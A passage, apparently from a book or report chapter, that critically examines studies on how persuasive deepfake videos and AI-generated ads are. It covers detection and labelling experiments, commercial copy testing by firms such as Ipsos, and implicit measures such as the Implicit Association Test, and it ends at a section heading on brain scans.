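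The study can't support that conclusion, partly because of how it measured change. Amacher and colleagues subtracted each person's first answer from the second and dropped any minus sign, so someone a video pushed away from its position counted the same as someone it persuaded. People also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. If a fifth of participants move up one step by chance and a fifth move down one step, the average change is zero, but the average without minus signs is 0.4 steps. Two videos that persuaded nobody would both score 0.4 and look equally effective. A comparison group that saw no video would have revealed this problem, but the study didn't include one.

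The fake videos also made the same argument as the real ones. The comparison therefore measures the effect of delivering an ordinary argument through synthetic video, and provides little evidence about the harm a clip can do by showing a known politician saying something they never said.

Even with better measurement, a finding of "no significant difference" would not show that two videos are equally persuasive. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if they were. In a small or noisy study, the data will usually not be surprising enough to reject that assumption, even if one video is more persuasive.

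An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, in one direction or the other, and tries to reject both possibilities. If $\hat d$ is the measured difference and $SE$ its standard error, the researcher can declare the videos equivalent at the usual 5 per cent level when

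$$\hat d - 1.645\,SE > -\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat d + 1.645\,SE < \Delta$$

In other words, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval has to lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

A margin of 1 point on a 100-point scale is generous for political video, because the average professional advertisement moves people by only 1 or 2 points. With a wider margin, a video with no effect could be judged equivalent to an effective one. Under the assumptions used earlier, the Utah Valley comparison had a standard error of about 2.3 points. Even if the measured difference were zero, the interval would run from −3.8 to 3.8, far outside the margin, and the result would be inconclusive.

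Showing equivalence takes a much larger study. For an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test when the two sources are equal, the standard error must be about 0.34 points, which would take roughly 12,000 respondents per source even with 100 videos from each. A large study can also find a difference that is statistically significant but negligible. If deepfakes score 0.5 points higher with a standard error of 0.2, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 90 per cent interval (0.2 to 0.8) still lies inside the equivalence margin.

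### Spotting a fake

Amacher and colleagues also report that only 16.4 per cent of the people who saw a deepfake identified it as one. The others did not necessarily believe the video was real, because they could also answer "unsure". Only 19.3 per cent of all participants called their video a deepfake. If half saw each kind, about 22 per cent of those who saw a real video must have called it fake. So participants seem to have had no ability to tell the two apart, and the 16.4 per cent figure also reflects their reluctance to call anything fake. A detection test needs real clips as well as fake ones, because otherwise someone who calls every clip fake would get a perfect score.

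Xue, Qian and colleagues ran a larger detection test, *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), published in November 2026 with responses collected a year earlier. They showed each of 973 Americans 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as cats playing or people cooking. Half were real recordings and half were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5 per cent of the clips correctly, when guessing would give 50 per cent, and were about equally accurate on real and generated clips.

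How accurately people identify AI-generated video depends heavily on the clips. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people recognised 79 per cent of animated stills as AI-generated but only 43 per cent of clips made from text alone. The researchers used six clips for each method and picked the best of several attempts, so the ranking may not hold for other clips. Viewers labelled 36 per cent of the real clips and 57 per cent of the generated ones as AI, which is less than half overall. These figures weigh slightly against the researchers' conclusion that viewers tended to assume footage was synthetic.

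Xue and colleagues also asked how certain people were of each answer and how likely they would be to share the clip with family or friends. People whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share clips they took to be recordings and less willing to share clips they took to be AI-generated. This is a correlation, and asking about the source just before asking about sharing may have made the source matter more than it does to someone scrolling on a phone. If the link is causal, overconfident viewers would help convincing fakes reach more people.

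Detection rates help predict how many viewers will take the mayor clip for a recording, but they don't measure persuasion, so they can't predict how the clip will affect her reputation. A generated clip of a cat can fool everyone without changing any opinions, and the Pelosi clip hurt her even though it fooled few people.

### Labels

Labels can help people who can't spot AI-generated material, but they seem to make little difference to how persuasive written arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the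 labels did not significantly change this effect.

This null result is more informative than Utah Valley's. With about 530 people per group and the 15-point spread assumed earlier, the 95 per cent interval for a label's effect would be about plus or minus 1.8 points. A label might still remove a fifth of the persuasive effect, but is unlikely to remove most of it.

Labels have a larger effect on images presented as evidence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online. Labels of any kind reduced belief in the posts' claims, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The wording mattered somewhat. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label stating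 that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. Labeling an image only as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would like, share or comment on the post.

The difference from Gallegos and colleagues' result makes sense. Readers who learn that AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes have no particular reason to discard it, because the argument is equally good whoever wrote it. But a picture of an arrest is evidence that the arrest happened only if it is a real photograph. The two studies also measured different things, since Gallegos and colleagues asked about opinions on policy and the other study asked about beliefs about events. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, likewise found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

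The communication researcher Franziska Marquart showed people an authentic video and a false accusation that it was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made the video less credible to them for at least three days but did not change their preferences on the policy it discussed.

For video, the closest equivalent to labels are the warnings tested by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues, which had large effects on judgements of guilt. These results don't show that labels work best on video, because the warnings filled the screen before the clip began, whereas a platform's label is a small line beside a post. No experiment here put the same label on the same claim in text, picture and video. How disclosure affects clicks on a live advertisement is a separate question.

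### Showing people false footage of the living

Researchers cannot test whether a deepfake harms a real politician's reputation without risking that harm. Von der Leyen did not agree to appear in a video that misrepresented her views on refugees, and the clip could also have stirred hostility towards refugees. Weikmann and colleagues judged the risk acceptable because invented material would have been less relevant to real disinformation. A university ethics board approved the study. The researchers also took steps to stop the clip from spreading and watermarked the versions they published.

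Clark and Lewandowsky avoided most of this harm by inventing their target, John Carter. But viewers have no long-standing loyalty to an invented person and no memory of what he normally says, and these are much of what a deepfake of a real politician acts on.

The usual safeguard is a debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception at the end of the study. Weikmann and colleagues showed participants the original interview and the web page it came from, gave advice on recognising manipulated footage, and required them to confirm that they understood von der Leyen had never made the statement. Clark and Lewandowsky needed a second version of the debriefing for participants they had falsely told that a real video was fake.

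A declaration shows that someone has read the correction and perhaps accepts it, but not that their opinion of von der Leyen has recovered. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, fact-checks corrected people's beliefs but didn't repair the reputational damage, and a debriefing is a kind of fact-check. Researchers could test for recovery better by repeating the questions about the person after the debriefing and comparing the answers with those of people who never saw the fake. This would still rely on what participants are willing to report, and a lingering dislike might show up only on an implicit measure.

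Studies of lasting damage also face a conflict over when to debrief participants. Researchers who debrief everyone on the first day cannot measure how long an uncorrected clip influences viewers, but if they wait a week, participants may repeat the false story, and some will never return for the last questionnaire. Researchers can at least send the correction to everyone who saw the clip, including those who dropped out, and avoid running the study in the weeks before the person in the clip stands for election.

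## Commercial ad testing

Companies often show a new advertisement to a few hundred people before paying to run it, a practice called copy testing. According to *Copy Test Methods* (Pechmann and Andrews, 2010), copy testing comes after focus groups have reacted to early ideas and rough drafts, and before tracking, which follows a published ad through surveys and sales data. Several testing companies have now copy-tested AI-generated ads. How closely their scores measure uplift depends on what goes into them.

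### From a viewing to a score

A copy test hides the ad among other material. In the laboratory tests that Haley and Baldinger describe in *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, interviewers recruited people in shopping centres to watch a ten-minute programme with one break of three commercials, only one of which was being tested. The interview afterwards took about half an hour and also covered two unrelated kinds of product, so that people couldn't easily tell which brand the test was about. Today's versions are quicker. In *Creative|Spark* (2025), the market research company Ipsos advertises a test that takes place in a "distracted environment" and gives results in as little as 24 hours.

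Interviewers measure recall by asking whether people remember an ad for a type of product, such as shampoo, without naming the brand. Recognition questions are easier, because interviewers show people the ad and ask whether they have seen it before. With either measure, testers also need to know the brand linkage, which is the percentage of people remembering the ad who connect it with the right brand. Watson (2026), in *From Noise to Noteworthy*, puts this at about two in three for ads in Ipsos's database. At that rate, if 30 per cent of people recognise an ad, only about 20 per cent connect it with the right brand.

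Other questions measure brand choice, such as which shampoo people would buy. The tester compares the answers with the same people's earlier answers, or with answers from a similar group who didn't see the ad. People may also report their emotions, or software may classify their facial expressions. Diagnostic ratings, such as "boring" or "told me something new", are meant to explain why an ad did well or badly.

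Finally, the tester compares the scores with a norm, the average for past ads in the company's database. System1, a testing company that specialises in emotion, has more than 100,000 ads in its database and rates each from 1.0 to 5.9 stars. The average American ad gets 2.4. (The company also uses the database to train an AI model that predicts scores, as PPC Land's *System1 adds AI layer to Test Your Ad* reports.)

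A norm shows how an ad compares with other ads, not whether it changed anyone's mind. If the average ad does nothing, an average score means no effect. Norms also go out of date. Watson's North American figures show that after a very heavy television campaign, 50 per cent of people recognised the ad in 2012 but only 31 per cent did in 2024. An ad that 40 per cent recognised would look poor against the 2012 norm but very good against the 2024 one.

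### How well the scores predict sales

The best-known attempt to check copy tests against sales came from the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an industry body. It began with a 1977 speech by Ted Dunn, who suspected that advertisers' old files contained the answer. A committee searched for usable cases for three years and found few. It then calculated that an experiment covering every aspect of copy testing would cost about $2 billion.

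The committee decided to start from known sales results. It looked for pairs of commercials for the same brand that had produced clearly different sales in split-cable tests, in which different households on a cable system receive different ads. Researchers then copy tested both commercials in places where neither had aired. By 1989 they had five pairs, all for established packaged goods, in which the better commercial produced 8 to 41 per cent more sales than the other. They tested the pairs with six methods and 12,000 to 15,000 interviews.

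| Measure | How often it picked the better seller |
|---|---|
| "One of the best ads I've seen recently" | 93% |
| Liking of the ad (average) | 87% |
| Recall of the brand, given only the type of product | 87% |
| "Told me something new about the product" | 87% |
| Overall rating of the brand (average) | 84% |
| First brand that comes to mind | 73% |
| Recall of the ad's main point | 60% |

When asked only after the ad, three questions about what people would choose or buy did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time.

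The success of liking surprised Haley and Baldinger. It is consistent with the warning that liking a video is different from being persuaded by it, because liking can help predict which shampoo commercial sells more without measuring persuasion. Haley and Baldinger relay several possible explanations, including that when people like an ad, they watch it more often and argue with it less. The project also compared ads, not individuals, so the people who liked a commercial were not necessarily the ones who bought the product.

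The percentages are also less reliable than they look. The 87 per cent for liking means 13 correct picks out of 15, but those 15 are the same five pairs tested by three methods. A useless measure would pick all five winners by luck one time in 32. Rossiter and Eagleson (1994) count 35 measures in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*, so luck alone could produce about one perfect record. Haley and Baldinger acknowledge both the small number of pairs and the risk of lucky results. The committee also rejected pairs whose sales differed by only a point or two, so the project can't show whether copy tests can distinguish between ads with nearly equal sales.

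Copy testing did less well in a later academic comparison, *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*. Copy testing picked the more effective ad in 59 per cent of cases, and people with some expertise in advertising did so in 55 per cent. Effectiveness was measured by how many people recalled the ad the next day, which should be easier to predict than sales.

Testing companies also validate their own products. Ipsos has compared more than 1,000 of its tests with marketing mix models, which use sales records to estimate the separate effects of advertising and other factors such as price. On a scale where the average is about 100, low-scoring ads had a sales impact of 77, average ones 101 and high-scoring ones 121. Ipsos describes this as a 44 per cent higher sales lift for the top performers, but 44 is the difference in points between the top and bottom groups. The top group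 beat the average group by only 20 per cent. Group averages also don't show how often the higher-scoring of two ads sells more, and readers need that information to interpret a company's report that human-made ads outscored AI-made ones.

### Ten brands, twenty ads

Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (May 2026) compared human-made ads with AI-generated ads for the same brands. Adam Peruta of Syracuse University took existing 30-second ads for ten brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. Google's Gemini analysed each ad and wrote a brief that could have produced it, then used the brief to write a concept and shot list for a new ad. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 turned the shot list into video. Ipsos tested all 20 ads on 3,000 American consumers. The human-made ads scored 14 per cent higher on Ipsos' short-term index and 17 per cent higher on its long-term one.

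The short-term Creative Effect Index combines two scores, Brand Attention and Behavior Change. Brand Attention measures how well people remember the ad and whether they link it to the right brand. Behavior Change measures the ad's potential to change which brand they choose. The long-term Equity Effect Index combines Brand Attention with Relationship Change, which measures the ad's potential to build a connection with the brand.

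Ipsos multiplies the scores. In an earlier Ipsos test, a Heinz ad with 120 for attention and 150 for behaviour change got a short-term index of 1.2 × 1.5 × 100 = 180. An ad can therefore come out about 14 per cent better overall by scoring 7 per cent better on both measures or 14 per cent better on attention alone. So the 14 per cent isn't an estimate of how much more persuasive the human-made ads were. Because Brand Attention enters both indexes, the long-term result is only partly independent of the short-term one.

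Attention is also the score that earlier exposure would distort most. The human-made ads came from major brands, and some participants had probably seen them. A familiar commercial is easier to remember and to link to its brand, though it can also bore people. The ARF project avoided the problem by testing in places where the commercials hadn't run. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) states that all the human-made ads dated from before 2021, to rule out the use of AI. This can't be right for an ad for Ray-Ban Meta glasses, since Facebook didn't rename itself Meta until October 2021.

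Ten pairs are also few. If the gaps between the two ads in each pair have a standard deviation of $s$ points, the 95 per cent interval for the average gap is

$$14 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}$$

With $s$ = 15, the interval runs from about 3 to 25 points, and with $s$ = 30, from about −7 to 35. The larger spread is quite possible, because individual ads in Ipsos's earlier test scored as low as 62 and as high as 180. The report's text gives no margin of error. It names a human-made Christmas-season ad for the pet shop Chewy as the most effective of the 20. If that ad scored 60 points more than the other human-made ads, it alone would raise the human-made average by 6 points.

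Gemini derived the briefs from the finished human-made ads, so those ads were bound to fit them, although Peruta says that the human and AI ads "started from the same brief". Details that Gemini left out of the briefs, such as timing or an actor's expression, didn't carry over to the AI ads. But the briefs also gave the AI ads ideas that professionals had already come up with. Both Cheerios ads scored near the top of Ipsos's database, and Ipsos credits the brief, which presents heart health as a way to be there for people who need you. The study doesn't show whether Gemini could have come up with that idea.

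The test also did not isolate the effect of the generator. Ipsos describes the AI ads as having had "no human creative intervention", but a creative professional at Syracuse operated the tools and considered several versions to avoid visible errors. Nobody edited the final film, replaced the music or added titles, though any agency would have. The process was therefore better than a single attempt but worse than what a competent advertiser would use. All the AI ads also came from one video generator, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

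The human-made comparison ads were also unusually good. Syracuse University reports that they scored 11 points above Ipsos's benchmark, while the AI-made ads scored 5 points below it. A score of 111 is 17 per cent higher than one of 95, which matches the long-term gap in Ipsos's report, although the university presents the figures as short-term results. The unedited AI ads would have trailed an average professional ad by about 5 points, which may be the more important result for someone who could never afford an agency.

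### Who noticed the AI

Ipsos reports that 25 per cent of people who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse University gives 13 per cent for the same group and adds that an equal share suspected AI had made the human-made ads. Neither explains the difference. The university may have divided by everyone in the study. If half the participants saw an AI ad and a quarter of those suspected it, they would make up 12.5 per cent of the total, which rounds to 13. By the same arithmetic, about 26 per cent of those who saw a human-made ad would have wrongly suspected AI.

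If the shares really were equal, participants couldn't tell the two kinds of ad apart, whichever figure is correct. The 25 per cent who Ipsos says "correctly detected" the AI ads would then simply have been suspicious of ads in general.

Viewers still rated the human-made ads slightly higher. For example, 55 per cent called them entertaining and 49 per cent called them imaginative, compared with 48 and 46 per cent for the AI-made ads. The gap was much wider when Ipsos asked about ads created with and without AI, with 46 per cent saying that ads made without AI were more emotionally engaging and 18 per cent choosing ads made with it. Ipsos presents this as a direct comparison of the two, but the question mentioned AI, and participants had never been told for certain which kind they had watched. Their answers probably reflect AI's reputation more than the 20 ads.

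### Other companies, other answers

Ipsos had found a much larger gap in October 2024. In *Misfits and the Machine*, Livadic reports a test of ten ads, all of which used AI, on 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and Japan. Livadic gave each ad a point for every stage that used AI (concept, script, audio, visuals and production) and counted ads with one or two points as human-led and the rest as AI-led. The human-led ads scored 23 per cent higher than the AI-led ads on Brand Attention, 38 per cent higher on the short-term index and 39 per cent higher on the long-term index.

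These ads were for different brands and had no common brief, so budgets or products could explain the gap as easily as AI. At least three of the human-led ads had won awards. One AI-led ad was an unofficial Oreo commercial that someone made by asking AI for one, and viewers found it confusing. It scored 62 on the short-term index, compared with an average of 94 for all the AI-led ads. If there were five AI-led ads, the other four averaged 102, slightly above the norm. The fall from 38 per cent in 2024 to 14 per cent in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI ads are catching up, even though generators have improved.

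Results from Ipsos's competitors vary widely. NielsenIQ (NIQ) published a study in December 2024 with more than 2,000 participants, according to ESM Magazine's *AI-Generated Ads May Have A Negative Effect On Consumer Perceptions*. People identified most of the AI ads without prompting and rated them as more annoying, boring and confusing than other ads, according to NIQ's *Will AI-generated advertising disrupt the creative industry*. The one ad they didn't immediately identify was made by a professional who had edited it repeatedly.

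*Rethinking AI-Generated advertising* (Erdem and Šídlová, 2025) reported on hundreds of ads in the database of Kantar, another testing company. Scores for ads that used AI ranged from very good to very bad. Those with obvious AI visuals did worse at getting both the ad and its brand noticed, but they may also have had smaller budgets or less careful makers. Ads that used AI produced stronger but, on balance, less positive emotions than other ads. One unofficial ad for the drinks brand Liquid Death got a strong emotional reaction but fell in the bottom quarter for brand memorability, because the brand was missing from the funniest scenes.

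System1 and the marketing agency Jellyfish found that 18 AI-assisted ads averaged 3.4 stars, against 2.3 for the more than 123,000 other ads in the comparison database, according to Marketing Edge's *The New Reality*. But the 18 included big-brand work and one-off creative experiments, while the database includes all sorts of ordinary commercials. A hand-picked set of human-made ads might also have beaten the average.

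Ipsos, Kantar, NIQ and System1 sell ad tests, so they benefit from any finding that makes AI ads seem unpredictable enough to need testing. Erdem and Šídlová end their advice to marketers with "Test, test, test". Jellyfish has a commercial interest in AI ads doing well, and Mi3's *Did somebody say just slop?*, part of a sponsored series, repeats Jellyfish's claim that a brand built with AI in one day scored in System1's top 10 per cent. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but the companies choose which ads to test and keep their scoring formulas largely private. The tests also don't establish how ads perform in the market, where NYU Stern reports that fully AI-generated image ads drew up to 19 per cent more clicks than ads by human experts.

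### From shampoo to flood walls

Researchers studying political video could hide the test clip among other material, as commercial ad testers do. If they put the flood clip in a ten-minute local programme between ads for shoes and a bank, participants would be less likely to guess the purpose of the study.

Brand linkage also has a useful equivalent. Viewers might remember the flooded high street vividly but mistake the clip for an insurance ad, or forget which side of the vote it supported. If a researcher finds no effect on support, asking viewers what the clip was promoting could help show whether they rejected the message or never connected it with the vote.

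For covert propaganda, though, a high linkage score can indicate failure. Unlike an advertiser, who wants people to remember who paid for the ad, someone spreading a forged clip of a mayor wants them to remember the accusation without ever learning its source. If a tester treated the forger as the brand and multiplied the scores as Ipsos does, a clip that nobody traced to the forger would score zero however much damage it did. Testers should therefore report memory, attribution and attitude change separately.

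Emotional scores can mislead in the same way. System1 gives its highest ratings to ads that make people feel intensely happy or pleasantly surprised, so a clip that wins votes for the wall by frightening residents might get only one star.

The evidence that these scores predict sales doesn't apply to politics either. The ARF project covered established food, health and beauty brands, which shoppers can try one week and abandon the next. A person voting on the flood wall may already have firm opinions, hears from opponents and votes only once. Hewitt and colleagues' archive of campaign experiments is closer to a norm database for politics.

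Commercial findings also reach political campaigners. In September, a campaign trade magazine published *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026), which described a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads. The headline presents that preference as better performance.

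## Implicit, eye-tracking and brain measures

Commercial ad tests rely mostly on what viewers report, so they may miss some of a picture's effects. Suppose opponents of the flood wall fill local feeds with generated pictures of the mayor beside sewage, rats and rotting food. The pictures contain no explicit claim. A resident who has scrolled past forty of them may feel a faint distaste at the mayor's name without knowing why. Another may notice the distaste but deny it because it seems an unfair reason to oppose someone.

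With an implicit measure, researchers infer a person's attitude from their speed or errors on a task instead of asking about it. Other instruments record eye movements, facial expressions or brain activity while people view the images or video.

### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can using two keys. The test is based on the assumption that people sort faster when they already associate the things that share a key. It needs a pair of opposites, so a researcher studying attitudes to the mayor might compare her with a rival. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood* used a five-block version to study personality. A version adapted to the mayor would look like this.

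| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | Mayor | Rival | 20 |
| 2 (practice) | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | 20 |
| 3 (test) | Mayor or pleasant words | Rival or unpleasant words | 60 |
| 4 (practice) | Rival | Mayor | 20 |
| 5 (test) | Rival or pleasant words | Mayor or unpleasant words | 60 |

Suppose a participant takes 700 milliseconds on average in block 3 and 850 in block 5. The usual score, called D, divides the difference by the standard deviation of that person's response times across both test blocks. If this is 300 milliseconds,

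$$D = \frac{850-700}{300} = 0.5$$

The positive score means the participant sorted faster when the mayor shared a key with pleasant words. Dividing by the standard deviation stops slow people from dominating the results. Someone who averages 1,400 and 1,700 milliseconds on the two pairings, with a standard deviation of 600, also scores 0.5. Practice with the first pairing can slow people down on the second, so half the participants should do the pairings in the opposite order.

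A score of 0.5 describes one person, so researchers measure persuasion by comparing group averages. If D averages 0.4 among people who didn't see the pictures and 0.3 among those who did, the persuasive effect is −0.1. This could mean that viewers came to like the mayor less or the rival more, since the score only compares the two. There is no accepted way to convert a change in D into votes.

### Feelings that spread from one picture to another

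The affect misattribution procedure can measure feelings about the mayor without comparing her with a rival. The researcher flashes a photograph of her for a fraction of a second, followed by an unfamiliar symbol, often a Chinese character shown to people who can't read Chinese. The researcher asks participants to ignore the photograph and say whether the symbol is more or less pleasant than average. If they call 45 per cent of symbols pleasant after seeing the mayor and 55 per cent after a grey square, their feelings about her have probably affected their judgement of the symbols. A researcher testing a generated video could use one of its frames as the photograph.

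Evaluative conditioning is a way of changing attitudes towards a person or brand by repeatedly showing that person or brand alongside something pleasant or unpleasant. Researchers can then measure the attitudes with an implicit test or with ordinary questions. In a good experiment, all participants might see the same portrait of a mayor and the same pictures of rubbish equally often, but only half would see them together. Any difference between the groups would then come from the pairing, not from a general mood of disgust or from seeing the mayor more often.

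Unlike this slideshow, a generator can put the mayor and the rubbish in one scene, in hundreds of variations. But a picture of her standing in a rubbish dump also suggests that she went there. The researcher should therefore ask viewers what they believe happened, to avoid mistaking an effect of false information for conditioning.

Procedures meant to change implicit measures usually have modest effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Procedures that directly strengthened an association raised implicit scores by 0.21 standard deviations compared with a neutral procedure, and those that directly weakened one lowered them by 0.23. Statistically significant results were overrepresented, so the true effects may be smaller.

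### A deepfake of a stranger

*Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, by Hughes, Fried and colleagues, reports much larger effects from seven preregistered experiments with 2,558 participants. Each participant watched or heard a stranger called Chris make either very positive or very negative statements about himself. They then took an IAT and answered questions about their attitudes and how they intended to behave towards him.

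Some participants saw genuine recordings and others saw deepfakes. The researchers made the first set of fake videos by modelling Chris's head from his own footage and replacing his positive statements with negative ones, or the reverse. For the second set, they needed only a little footage of Chris because they used a large store of another person's speech. They also cloned Chris's voice for audio clips. The table gives the difference between the positive and negative versions in standard deviations.

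| Participants | Self-reported attitude | Implicit attitude | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw genuine video | 2.60 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| Saw deepfake video, first method | 2.24 | 1.16 | not given |
| Saw deepfake video, second method | 2.35 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| Heard deepfake audio | 3.21 | 1.41 | 3.06 |
| Recognised a deepfake | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Recognised a deepfake and already knew they were possible | 1.98 | 1.35 | 1.38 |

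On the flood-wall scale, 2.60 standard deviations would be 78 points out of 100, far more than any political advertisement achieves. The difference is this large partly because participants knew nothing else about Chris and partly because the experiment compared two opposite extremes. There was no control group that saw neither version, so the results can't show how far a negative deepfake would lower opinion from its starting point and don't measure a persuasive effect in the usual sense.

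Implicit measures are more informative about how deepfakes compare with genuine clips. In a study by Hughes and colleagues, deepfakes had 91 per cent of the effect of genuine material on self-reported attitudes (95 per cent interval 80 to 103), 97 per cent on implicit attitudes (76 to 121) and 98 per cent on intentions (81 to 118). Hughes and colleagues call deepfakes "just as effective", but they used a non-inferiority test, which can show only that deepfakes were not worse by more than a chosen margin. The interval for implicit attitudes is consistent with deepfakes being up to 24 per cent less effective.

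The IAT makes it less likely that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers expected, because that is harder to do on a timed sorting task. However, Forscher and colleagues note that people can fake an IAT if they have specific instructions. Random variation in response times also makes an effect look smaller in standard deviations, so the smaller implicit effects don't show that implicit attitudes changed less.

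Forty-four per cent of participants had not known that deepfakes were possible. After an explanation, people could tell fake clips from genuine ones only moderately well, with a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent (the average of the success rates on fake and genuine clips, where guessing gives 50). Those who already knew about deepfakes were nearly twice as likely to recognise one.

The effects among people who recognised a deepfake are the most worrying result, but some of these people were probably guessing. An accuracy of 68 per cent could mean, for example, that 66 per cent of people called the deepfakes fake and 30 per cent called genuine clips fake. Up to 30 of every 66 people who correctly identified a deepfake might then have been guessing. However, guessing can't explain the whole effect. If the guessers had shown a typical effect of 2.4 and the rest none, the average would have been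 about 1.1, below the 2.18 that Hughes and colleagues found.

A more serious problem is that the researchers asked whether the clip was fake after people had watched it and learned what deepfakes are, so some may have become suspicious only after forming an opinion of Chris. Chris was also a stranger, so the studies of von der Leyen and Pelosi are better evidence of how a clip that viewers disbelieve affects a known politician's reputation, though they relied on self-report.

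### Scores that change from week to week

Critics object that a person's score on an implicit measure is unstable. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* reports an average correlation of 0.50 between people's scores on two occasions, across 58 studies. A test–retest reliability of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The affect misattribution procedure has a similar problem. One version, described in *Development and initial validation of the implicit internalized sexual orientation stigma measure*, had test–retest figures of 0.46 to 0.67.

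Low reliability makes an IAT a poor basis for judging one resident's attitude. It matters less in an experiment that compares the averages of large groups, but the experiment still needs more respondents, because a measurement before the clip adds less precision. In the studies that Forscher and colleagues combined, scores before and after correlated at 0.74 for self-report but only 0.35 for implicit measures. Using the formula given earlier for survey experiments, adjusting for the first score reduces the number of respondents needed by about 55 per cent with self-report and 12 per cent with an implicit measure.

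Defenders reply that an unstable score can still be accurate, just as a thermometer can correctly give different readings on two days. *Best research practices* also reports an average internal consistency of 0.80, meaning that different parts of a single test agree fairly well. The test must therefore be measuring something systematic that varies between occasions. Sensitivity to short-term changes would be an advantage in an experiment on what a clip does to people in the next few minutes.

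This is a reasonable defence against the charge that IAT scores are mostly noise, but it doesn't establish that the systematic part reflects an attitude. It could partly reflect how well someone switches between tasks that day. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses*, used statistical models to separate the processes behind responses to a race IAT, with data from 2,036 people tested twice. The part that reflected accuracy was adequately stable, but the part that reflected liking and disliking was not. They conclude that the associations either depend on context or are stable but hard to measure.

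### From changed scores to changed behaviour

Critics also point out that implicit scores predict behaviour only weakly. Forscher and colleagues list earlier reviews in which the correlation between the two ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. Squaring these figures shows that implicit scores accounted for between 1 and 8 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

For persuasion research, it matters more whether changing an implicit score changes behaviour. Forscher and colleagues found that most procedures barely affected behaviour, even when they changed implicit scores. Procedures that made people feel threatened had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations on behaviour and almost none on implicit scores, though behaviour was measured for only six of these procedures. In the 63 studies with enough data, the researchers found no evidence that procedures changed behaviour by changing implicit scores.

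The missing indirect effect does not rule out an influence of implicit attitudes on behaviour, because the two correlations involved were so weak that any effect would be hard to detect. A change of 0.23 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between procedure and score, and the correlation between score and behaviour in these studies was 0.09. Their product is an indirect effect of about 0.01, which would be negligible even if it were real. Either way, a campaign that changed residents' IAT scores would have little reason to expect more votes.

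Forscher and colleagues suggest several reasons why they might have missed a real link. Noise in implicit measures can hide it, and many of the studies measured behaviour by a single act, such as how close someone sat to another person. About 82 per cent of the samples consisted entirely of university students, and most studies concerned relations between social groups. In some studies, researchers told participants to fake their responses, which would change their scores without changing their attitudes.

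The meta-analysis also left out studies of newly formed attitudes, so it would have excluded the experiments on Chris. Forscher and colleagues describe one such study, by Smith, Ratliff and Nosek, in which people read about unfamiliar policy proposals that the researchers had randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. Implicit attitudes statistically accounted for the effect of the party label on self-reported attitudes, both immediately and five days later. The flood wall may be more like these proposals than like the long-standing racial attitudes in much of the meta-analysis, but the result concerns self-reported attitudes, not behavior.

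Implicit and self-reported attitudes agree best in politics, with a correlation of about 0.70 for attitudes to Democrats and Republicans. This supports the validity of the IAT in politics but also makes it less necessary, since a direct question gives much the same answer. An IAT is most useful in a persuasion test when people have a reason to hide their reaction, as they may after a debriefing about a deepfake.

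### Eyes, faces and brains

Researchers can record the body's responses without asking people questions, and can track those responses moment by moment during a video. They still have to infer what each response means.

| Method | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest and jump, using infrared light reflected from the eye | Whether interest, confusion or suspicion held the gaze |
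| Facial coding | Movements of the brows, mouth and other features on camera, which software sorts into expressions | Feelings that don't show, and smiles that are only polite |
| Skin and heart sensors | Sweat, pulse and breathing | Whether the excitement is pleasant |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity at the scalp, with precise timing | Activity deep in the brain |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain, over a few seconds | Which thought or feeling caused the change |

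The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, responds to various strong emotions. If it becomes more active while residents watch the flood clip, they may be frightened, or they may be excited by the spectacle. Inferring persuasion from brain activity therefore requires more guesswork than asking residents whether they now support the wall, even though a brain image looks like direct evidence.

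### Brain scans and sales

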